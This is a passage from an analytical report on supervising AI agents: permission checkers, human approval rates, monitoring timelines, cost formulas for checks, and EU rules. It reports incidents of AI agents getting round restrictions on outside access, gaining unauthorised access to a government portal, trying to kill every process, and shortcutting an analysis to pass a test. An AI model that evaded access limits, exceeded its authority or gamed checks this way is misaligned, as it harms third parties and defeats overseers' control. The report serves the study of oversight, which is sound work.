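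The slower second stage avoids about 809 false blocks but lets through one more harmful action. This looks like a reasonable trade, because a false block typically leads to one retry, and an agent that hit 849 of them would keep falling back to asking the user. Even so, at these rates, a company whose agents take a million actions a day, 1,000 of them harmful, should expect the checker to miss about 170 of the harmful ones. A person with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would miss more than 860.

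Performance also depends heavily on the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The checker let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. This was partly because step 2 lets edits to project files skip the model's review, and these edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When an expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

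Even among the 160 actions that reached it, the checker missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say these results reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's. They chose requests that were hard to judge, so their rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also tested the system in its first weeks, and Anthropic has since changed the model and many of the rules. Still, vague requests like the one to clean up old branches are common, and a deployer whose users often write them may catch fewer than 83% of overeager actions.

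### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It sampled sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed it to use their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

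These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions out of a million. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule out this possibility.

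Auto mode was also still optional, so users chose whether to turn it on. Those who did may have been more experienced or worked on different projects, which could raise or lower the risk. Accounts that share their data may be unusual, and the grading model may have made mistakes. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is much stronger evidence because the person and the checker judged the same commands.

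### Checking the steps before an action

A checker that reviews proposed actions can fail to notice that the agent skipped an earlier step it should have taken. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tries to solve this for customer service. It uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into a flowchart in advance. Before the agent answers each message from a customer, a second model works out where each of the customer's requests is on the flowchart and gives the agent the next required step. If the agent tries to change data too early, the software holds back the action and the second model gives new guidance.

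Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 on simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Averaged over the three companies, the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% without a checker to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. It rose from 46% to 62% for the airline and from 60% to 61% for the shop, a difference small enough to be noise.

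PolicyGuard, an earlier checker by the same team, reads the whole conversation but intervenes only when the agent proposes to change data. It reached just 20% in telecoms. Much of the telecoms work is diagnosing a fault, telling the customer what to do on their own phone and checking whether it worked. If the agent gives instructions without diagnosing the fault, it may never propose a change that a checker could block.

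Checking the action alone was enough to enforce outright prohibitions. In airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a forbidden change, PolicyGuard succeeded on all four attempts in every task, while PolicyGuide did so in 92% of tasks. Having a separate model do the tracking also mattered. On a smaller set of shop tasks, the full system scored 73%, an agent with the flowchart but no second model scored 35%, and an agent with neither scored 58%.

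PolicyGuide advises the agent more than it controls it. An agent that ignores the guidance can still make the change, and if the second model fails, the software lets the action through. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation. Kang and colleagues say it should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. Their results independently support the idea that one model can improve another's compliance, but they don't confirm Anthropic's error rates. The details of a checker matter, because the gates in Im's study also used a model to check customer-service agents but had no reliable effect.

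### Combining a person with a checker

Adding a second reviewer can make the first less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of checking its output. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations from an AI system made people rely on it too much, unless the explanations made its answers easier to verify. They also cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

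The combined catch rate of 89.6% in Anthropic's study holds only if people read prompts as carefully with a checker as without one, but the testers didn't know of any checker they could rely on. Someone who knows that a model has already cleared a command has less reason to read it, so the gain from adding a person could be even smaller than half a percentage point.

A deployer could instead have the checker flag suspicious actions and let a person decide. In one group in Yan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants in this group approved 46.1% of the overreach, while people who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40.3%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably better at refusing overreach, perhaps because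 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

If the software had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all 7 cases of overreach, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the user's tasks required. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to this design, because a block stands unless the user overrides it. The user can approve an action from a list of recent denials, which corrects false blocks without asking a person to review every flagged action, which they may approve without checking carefully.

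Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although testers in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers were judging single commands in a stream of routine prompts. An engineer who reviews one database change a week, and can see the request and its consequences, has a much better chance of noticing a mistake. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the extra information would help, but even with the most informative prompt, their volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

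## Watching a running agent and stopping it

A deployer can also let an agent act without prior approval and step in when something goes wrong. After an observer or an alert flags a problem, people work out what is happening, halt the agent, and undo the damage. The harmful action has already begun when the problem is flagged, so the result depends on how quickly they respond.

### The timing condition

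Supervision of this kind prevents lasting harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm becomes permanent

The time limit for responding runs from the agent's harmful action. If stopping the agent doesn't reverse the damage, someone also has to reverse it within that limit.

Suppose agent A7, which works for the shop in the earlier examples, changes a delivery address at 10:02 and the customer then fails the identity check. A script that reads the log every ten minutes raises an alert at 10:10. An employee opens it at 10:40, sees that the check failed, suspends the agent and restores the old address by 10:50. The response takes 48 minutes and the parcel leaves at 16:00, so the shop meets the condition easily. If A7 had made the change at 15:30, a response of the same length would have ended 18 minutes after the parcel left.

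Some harms grow steadily instead of becoming permanent at one moment. If A7 issued a wrong $200 refund every minute, a response that took 48 minutes would cost the shop $9,600 without a cap. The shop's $2,000 daily cap would stop the refunds after ten minutes, even if nobody was watching.

A real case from 2026 did not meet the condition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, getting around restrictions on its outside access. OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm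 was mild, but closing the post could not undo it.

When an agent publishes information, people may have to respond before the first reader copies it, which leaves them almost no time. But the model had spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions before it posted anything. A monitor that recognised those attempts could have stopped it then, so the most useful alert is often for a step before the harmful action.

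### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic had not yet released auto mode. In this study, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

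Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they check actions before they run, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting.

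The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A user who looked only at the end of each turn would usually see a mistake within a minute, soon enough to reverse a file edit but too late to recall an email. The longest turns are more worrying. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

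Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its public API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Claude judged each action on its own, using the surrounding text. The study therefore combines usage measurements with a model's estimates:

| Finding | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, rising to over 40% with experience | Usage data |
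| Claude Code turns that users interrupted | 5%, rising to about 9% with experience | Usage data |
| API actions by agents with at least one safeguard | 80% | Claude's estimate |
| API actions with a human involved in some way | 73% | Claude's estimate |
| Irreversible API actions | 0.8% | Claude's estimate |

When Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message can look like supervision when the agent is only sorting it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

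The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. An agent that took irreversible actions at that rate would take one about every 125 actions, and stopping the agent, however quickly, would not undo them. The averages also don't show whether people were involved in those particular actions.

### When the agent stops itself

An agent that asks before acting is easy to stop in time, because it does nothing while it waits for an answer. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

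Claude sorted these stops by reason. About 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Many of these questions would help the user get the right result, but only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks. An agent also has to recognise that it is uncertain before it can ask. The agent in the "old branches" example chose which branches to delete when it could have asked.

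Training can also make an agent less inclined to stop. According to OpenAI, its earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while its model built for long tasks often kept trying. Persistence helps with hard problems, but it removes some of the pauses in which a person could notice trouble. A deployer who relies on an agent to stop itself should check that a newer model still does so.

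### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic takes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. These users may have learned which moments matter and stopped paying attention to the rest. They may instead be supervising less, and interruptions may have risen for other reasons.

One such reason is the change of mode. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but a user with auto-approval on has to interrupt. Suppose the interruption rate within each mode never changes with experience, and sessions in both modes contain the same number of turns. Let *a* be the rate with auto-approval and *m* the rate without it:

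0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. If people interrupted auto-approved turns and other turns at these rates, the shift between modes would explain the whole rise without anyone becoming better at supervising. Such a large gap is possible, but other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

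Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken the optimistic reading. Claude attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but an interruption rate mostly measures how often people redirect the work.

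Two other findings suggest that people step in less as agents improve or tasks grow. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. On the public API, Claude judged that humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Staff may have needed to correct a better agent less often, and approving every step becomes impractical on a long task. Neither finding shows neglect, but if we count fewer interventions as a good sign, we can't easily treat more interruptions as evidence of good supervision.

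Users who turned approval prompts off may have given up little protection, since Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands when a prompt asked them directly. The study shows that experienced users supervise agents differently. It doesn't establish whether their supervision is better, because it didn't measure how often people watching an agent catch dangerous actions. Someone could measure this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in auto-approved sessions and counting how many users interrupt in time.

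### What a person needs before a stop button helps

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, are more pessimistic. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine research tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four requirements:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, where it fails and which controls exist.
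- Observation: the user can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its result.
- Control: the user can limit its tools and data, require confirmation or forbid a course of action.
- Timely intervention: the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and controls. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they studied tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes controls, but gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

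Even a complete account can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to get through them. That would delay any decision, and a running agent would keep adding messages in the meantime.

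In the laboratory, one agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone watching only for an error message or a strange result would have had no reason to stop the agent.

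The lead researcher had a faster check for another task, in which the agent had to identify when a fly's legs were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong. A supervisor can see this at a glance, without reading a log. But the check misses some mistakes. For example, if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks plausible.

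Passi and Singh disagree with the optimistic reading of Anthropic's data most directly over how experience affects attention. Anthropic suggests that experienced users develop better instincts for when to step in, but Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. They also worry that a person with a stop button but little understanding of the system will be blamed for failures that its builder or deployer made likely.

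Despite their disagreement, both sides want tools that give users a trustworthy view of an agent's work, and neither thinks a person should approve every action. They may disagree partly because they studied different kinds of work. Programmers can often test whether code runs, as Anthropic points out, but a scientific result can look correct even when the agent used the wrong method.

The fieldwork is also limited evidence about live supervision. The laboratory's researchers usually ran an agent and examined its records afterwards, so the fly cases show how errors get past a check of the result, but not how often a person watching the agent would have caught them. Passi and Singh's claim that monitoring in real time is even harder rests more on their reasoning and on other research than on the fieldwork. Their reasoning is persuasive, since a live observer has to interpret the same material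 in less time.

### Two hours at Meta

*Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, *Guardian*, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta told an engineer to take actions that exposed a large amount of sensitive user and company data to some employees. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the incident lasted about two hours and triggered a "Sev-1" internal alert.

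Those two hours cover the whole exposure, so it's unclear how long Meta took to notice it and how long to fix it. Meta said the data did not leak outside. If so, the company acted in time to prevent an outside leak, but it couldn't undo what any employees had already read. Because the engineer had already followed the agent's advice, stopping the agent wouldn't have ended the exposure, and someone had to close the access itself.

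Even when an alert is immediate, deciding how to respond can take up most of the response time. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, a reviewer has to determine whether a flagged decision was a defensible judgement or discrimination, which takes knowledge of the field as well as practice in handling alerts. If the alert goes to someone without that knowledge, finding a person who can interpret it takes more time.

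### Monitoring sequences of actions at OpenAI

After the GitHub post and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that checks the model's whole trajectory so far, instead of one action at a time, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary.

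The monitor can pause the session before it alerts the user, who then examines the work and either lets it continue or stops it for good. The monitor still has to notice the problem and pause the session before the harm becomes permanent, but the user can then take as long as necessary to understand the problem. A false alarm delays the work, so this arrangement suits work that can wait. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

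OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It didn't publish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The recreated runs didn't always repeat the original behaviour, and the safeguards are likely to catch incidents that helped shape them more easily than new ones.

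In one of the low-severity misses, some processes on a machine had got stuck, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it could run. If it had run, it would have taken effect almost at once, leaving people little or no time to intervene. A low severity rating can therefore reflect luck as well as a small potential for harm.

OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, though the company could only report circumvention it had detected.

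### Eighty-eight days and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that held statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for its own response.

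Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | To 10 September | 29 days or more |
| From the email to taking the portal offline | To 15 September | 5 days |

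Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI took almost eight weeks to recognise the access, although it had enough information to identify it. OpenAI found it only while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident. The government agency also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

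OpenAI attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an address the agency used for security reports from the public, and agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They spent the following days confirming the problem before taking the portal offline.

Parts of OpenAI's account changed after the notification. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By late September, the company was describing access to internal files and credentials, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agency had to assess the damage from an account that was still incomplete nearly three months after the event.

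Nobody could undo the agent's reading of the files, so for that harm the timing condition failed almost immediately. The weakness in the portal remained open to others for 88 days. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which may shorten the first stage. But even if OpenAI had noticed the access the day it happened, the same delays in notifying the agency and closing the portal would have left the weakness open for 34 days.

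## Choosing how much control each kind of action needs

The two arguments for oversight support different measures. Agents may not follow instructions, so a deployer has to prevent actions that would cause severe or permanent harm, by making them impossible or checking them before they run. People also need to see what an agent did in order to correct it, so a deployer needs records of all actions, including those that nothing blocks. Logging takes few resources and delays nobody. Prevention takes up reviewers' time and stops some harmless work, so the deployer has to decide which actions justify it.

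### Actions rather than agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The scale describes whole systems, so it can't determine how much control a particular action needs. For example, the shop's agent A7 decides its own steps both when it looks up an order and when it deletes a customer's account, so its level is the same for both actions.

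Autonomy is also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. In its study of API traffic, Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and Anthropic uses them only for comparison.

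Assigning one level of control to each tool is too coarse. A refund tool can pay out $40 or $4,000, so the level should also depend on the inputs. It may also depend on earlier steps, since an email to one customer is riskier if the agent has just read another customer's file.

### When a check is worth its cost

For one kind of action, such as refunds of roughly the same size, let *p* be the violation rate, *c* the catch rate of a proposed check, and *L* the avoidable loss per violation, which is the damage that blocking the action would prevent and nobody could undo afterwards. Without the check, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. The check reduces that loss by *c* × *p* × *L*.

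Suppose the check costs *k* per action. If it also blocks a share *b* of harmless actions, at a cost of *F* each, false blocks add about *b* × *F* per action when violations are rare. The check therefore pays when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + *b* × *F*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *c* gives the break-even loss, above which the check is worth having:

*L* = (*k* + *b* × *F*) / (*p* × *c*)

The table below is based on assumed values for the violation rate (0.1%) and for the cost of each human review ($2, or two minutes at $60 an hour), each automated check (1 cent), and each false block by an automated check (50 cents). The catch rates come from the tests described earlier, except for the 80%.

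| Check | Catch rate | Cost per action, including false blocks | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person as attentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $2.00 | $14,700 |
| Attentive person | 80% | $2.00 | $2,500 |
| Attentive person who also refuses 10% of harmless actions, at $10 each | 80% | $3.00 | $3,750 |
| Automated check with Anthropic's March error rates | 83% | $0.012 | $14 |
| Automated check with the error rates from Ji and colleagues' hard cases | 29.7% | $0.17 | $570 |
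| Person added to an automated check, as in Anthropic's study | 0.57% extra | $2.00 | $351,000 |

The answer varies almost sixfold depending on how attentive the reviewer is, and a deployer can't assume the higher catch rate. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study came close to that rate with the most informative prompt, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

A second check is worth adding only if it catches enough violations that the first one misses. In Anthropic's study, human reviewers caught so few additional violations that their review would be worth the expense only if a mistake cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

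The violation rate matters just as much. On Ji and colleagues' hard cases, agents would break rules far more often than once in a thousand actions. If 10% of such actions were violations, the break-even loss for the same poor checker would fall from $570 to about $5.

The avoidable loss, *L*, is smaller when an action can be reversed. If a shop can recover three-quarters of a wrong $4,000 refund, *L* is $1,000. When people can notice and reverse a mistake before the harm becomes permanent, *L* is close to zero, and reviewing the records afterwards is enough.

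Human review can become the main expense of running an agent. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites McKinsey's figures for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and the model's tokens made up 20 to 25%. With that split, halving the human work would cut variable costs by more than a third. Pan doesn't explain how McKinsey arrived at the figures and expects them to differ elsewhere.

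A deployer that counts only its own losses will check too little. Shavit and colleagues note that several parties could have prevented the mistaken purchase of a plane ticket in their cheesecake example, and each can blame the others afterwards. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Without that, the rule gives the right answer only if the deployer chooses to include customers' losses in *L*.

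### Where expected loss misleads

The rule averages over many actions, so it suits small refunds, because a shop makes thousands of them and can survive each mistake. It works badly for a loss that would put the shop out of business.

Suppose a shop would lose $50 million and go bankrupt if its customer database were destroyed. The deployer guesses that an agent with permission to delete records would destroy the database once in 100 million actions. The expected loss is then 50 cents per action, which is less than the $2 a review costs, so under the rule the agent should act without review. But confirming that guess would take about 300 million actions that leave the database intact. If the true rate is one in a million, the expected loss is $50 per action, and the shop could not have learned this from its own experience.

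Correlated mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of making a $10,000 mistake. The company will lose an average of $10,000 a day. If the agents err independently, the chance of ten or more mistakes on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, the average loss is the same, but the company loses $10 million in a single day about once every three years.

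Human approval doesn't solve this. With a 0.1% violation rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of violations, 1,000 actions still leave an 18% chance that at least one violation gets through. For harm on this scale, the deployer should remove the agent's permission to take the action and any other route to the same result. Staff can then do the work in the few cases where it is needed.

A deployer can sometimes reduce the possible harm instead. If the deployer keeps tested backups that the agent can't reach and limits it to ten deletions an hour, a mistaken deletion becomes a nuisance. The deployer can then apply the ordinary rule to deletions.

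### A customer-service agent

The table applies this reasoning to agent A7. Software records every action, whatever its level.

| Action | Level of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Record only, with access limited to the current customer's orders | Looking changes nothing, and the log would reveal misuse |
| Send an email | Automated check before sending | Nobody can recall an email, but there are too many for a person to read |
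| Refund $40 | Automated check, with a daily cap on the total | The loss is too small for human review but large enough to justify a cheap check |
| Refund $4,000 | Human approval, after the software confirms an identity check | The loss is large, and such refunds are rare enough for a person to examine properly |
| Delete records | Action made impossible | One mistake could permanently destroy many records, and staff can handle genuine requests |

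The two refunds differ because of the break-even figures. At a violation rate of 0.1%, an attentive reviewer would cost $2 for each $40 refund and save about 3 cents.

The decision on the $4,000 refund is closer. Without an automated check, an attentive reviewer would save $3.20 per refund, but one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would save only 54 cents. If an automated check had already caught 83% of the violations, even the attentive reviewer would save only 54 cents. Human approval would then pay for itself only if the agent got at least one in about 270 large refunds wrong.

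Large refunds may need human approval more than small ones do. The customer-service agent in *Concordat* broke a confirmation rule in 23% of runs when customers pressured it, and people may push harder for $4,000 than for $40. A human reviewer can also phone the customer or inspect the returned goods, which a model reading the conversation can't do. But a shop should be willing to drop the approval step if it finds that its large refunds are almost always correct.

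Email is the hardest of the five to classify, because the harm it can do depends on its content. A wrong delivery date usually does little harm, but a message containing another customer's address could be a serious breach of privacy. Software can restrict the recipient to the address on the customer's account and block attachments. A model can then check the text, and the shop could require approval for unusual messages, such as those that admit legal liability.

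### When to loosen or tighten control

A run of clean actions justifies loosening control only if it is long enough. The deployer should put the upper bound on the violation rate into the rule. With the 3/*n* bound and an attentive reviewer at $2 per review, 300 clean actions give a break-even loss of $250, and 3,000 give $2,500. A shop that requires approval for $1,000 refunds could reasonably drop that requirement after about 1,200 clean refunds, if those refunds were independent and resembled future requests.

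The recorded refunds also have to be free of violations that reviewers missed. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of violations, the shop needs about 8,800 refunds with no noticed violations to establish the same bound. Carefully checking a random sample afterwards gives better evidence than a long list of approvals.

One violation among the 1,200 refunds would raise the bound from 0.25% to about 0.4% and lower the break-even loss to roughly $630, so $1,000 refunds would need approval again. The cause of an incident usually matters more than the change in the estimate. If A7 refunded the wrong order because it confused two similar order numbers, it could also email the wrong customer or change the wrong address, so the shop should tighten control of those actions too.

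Giving an agent a new tool can change the risk of actions it could already take. Reading a customer's file is fairly safe for an agent that can only reply to that customer, but less safe once the agent can also post to a public website. The deployer should therefore reconsider the level of control for every kind of action when adding a tool.

When a deployer switches to a new model, the clean runs from the old model become weaker evidence that the agent is reliable. The deployer can still use the logs to find the situations that caused trouble and test the new model on those first. Software companies often release new code to 1% of users before everyone else, and a deployer can do the same with a new model. If A7 handles 100,000 refunds a month, the new model would handle 1,000 of them while the old level of control stays in place.

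Pan suggests judging human checkpoints by whether they catch serious problems, change what the agent does, or only add delay. He adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. In that case, the deployer should be able to say what risk the checkpoint controls.

### The dispute over autonomy

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy Lee argues that ordinary ways of supervising people will work for agents. He was responding to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that organisations might have to cut back on costly human verification or lose to competitors. Lee points out that people already delegate work to others who may pursue their own goals, and that societies have developed many ways to supervise them.

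An employer gives a new employee a key to one office instead of the whole building. Lee thinks access is easier to limit this way for agents, because a deployer can create a separate copy for each task and give each copy only the files it needs. Once a coding agent finishes, programmers can test its work, review it, release it gradually and reverse it if something goes wrong. Review can range from almost none at a video game start-up to months at a large hospital system. Lee accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly.

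Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They drew on research and product marketing to judge how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that it increases the risks to safety, privacy and security, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They look more favourably on semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

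Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents that become more useful with fewer interruptions.

All three positions are compatible with no longer requiring people to approve every action. Timothy Lee often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking permission to do, and soon allowed many common commands in advance. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control but don't ask them to approve each step. The 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers supports dropping the requirement, but the better results with clearer requests suggest that approval can work for a small number of important actions. Anthropic's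 preferred alternative, watching the agent and interrupting it, still has no measured catch rate.

The sharper disagreement is over whether limits will hold. Lee writes that an agent in a separate virtual machine can't affect the world beyond it. Mitchell and colleagues reply in effect that an agent able to write new code can create security breaches its developers never foresaw. Evidence from 2026 supports some of their concern, since an OpenAI model got around restrictions on its outside access and posted its work publicly. Tests of policy engines partly support Lee, since limits reliably stopped the actions they covered. His argument is strongest for software, which people can test and roll back. It is weaker for Agent A7, because A7 can't do its job inside a sealed sandbox and a sent email can't be rolled back.

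Part of the dispute depends on a definition. Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale puts any system that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. But their written definition covers only code that goes beyond set constraints, so a coding agent confined to a working sandbox would be semi-autonomous. Under that definition, Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of what Lee recommends.

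Mitchell and colleagues support their claim that risk rises with autonomy more with argument and examples than with measurement. In one example, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic. But those people had independent evidence, which someone approving a shell command usually lacks.

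Anthropic found few groups of actions that scored high on both risk and autonomy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, because deployers may give agents independence mainly where little can go wrong. The data can't show what would happen if they gave the same independence to agents doing riskier work.

Anthropic also says that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares its longest Claude Code turns, at about 42 minutes, with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures running time and the other measures task difficulty. The estimate is also for tasks the model completes half the time, and it doesn't measure how much damage the failures would do.

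It is not yet clear whether Bengio and Hinton's prediction about competition is right. Human oversight is costly, so companies have a reason to cut it, and many Claude Code users already skip some approval prompts. Replacing approval by inattentive users with an automated check may reduce safety only slightly, or even improve it. The prediction would be much more worrying if companies also removed limits on actions that could do severe or permanent harm.

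### Rules in the European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act requires records and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

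The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

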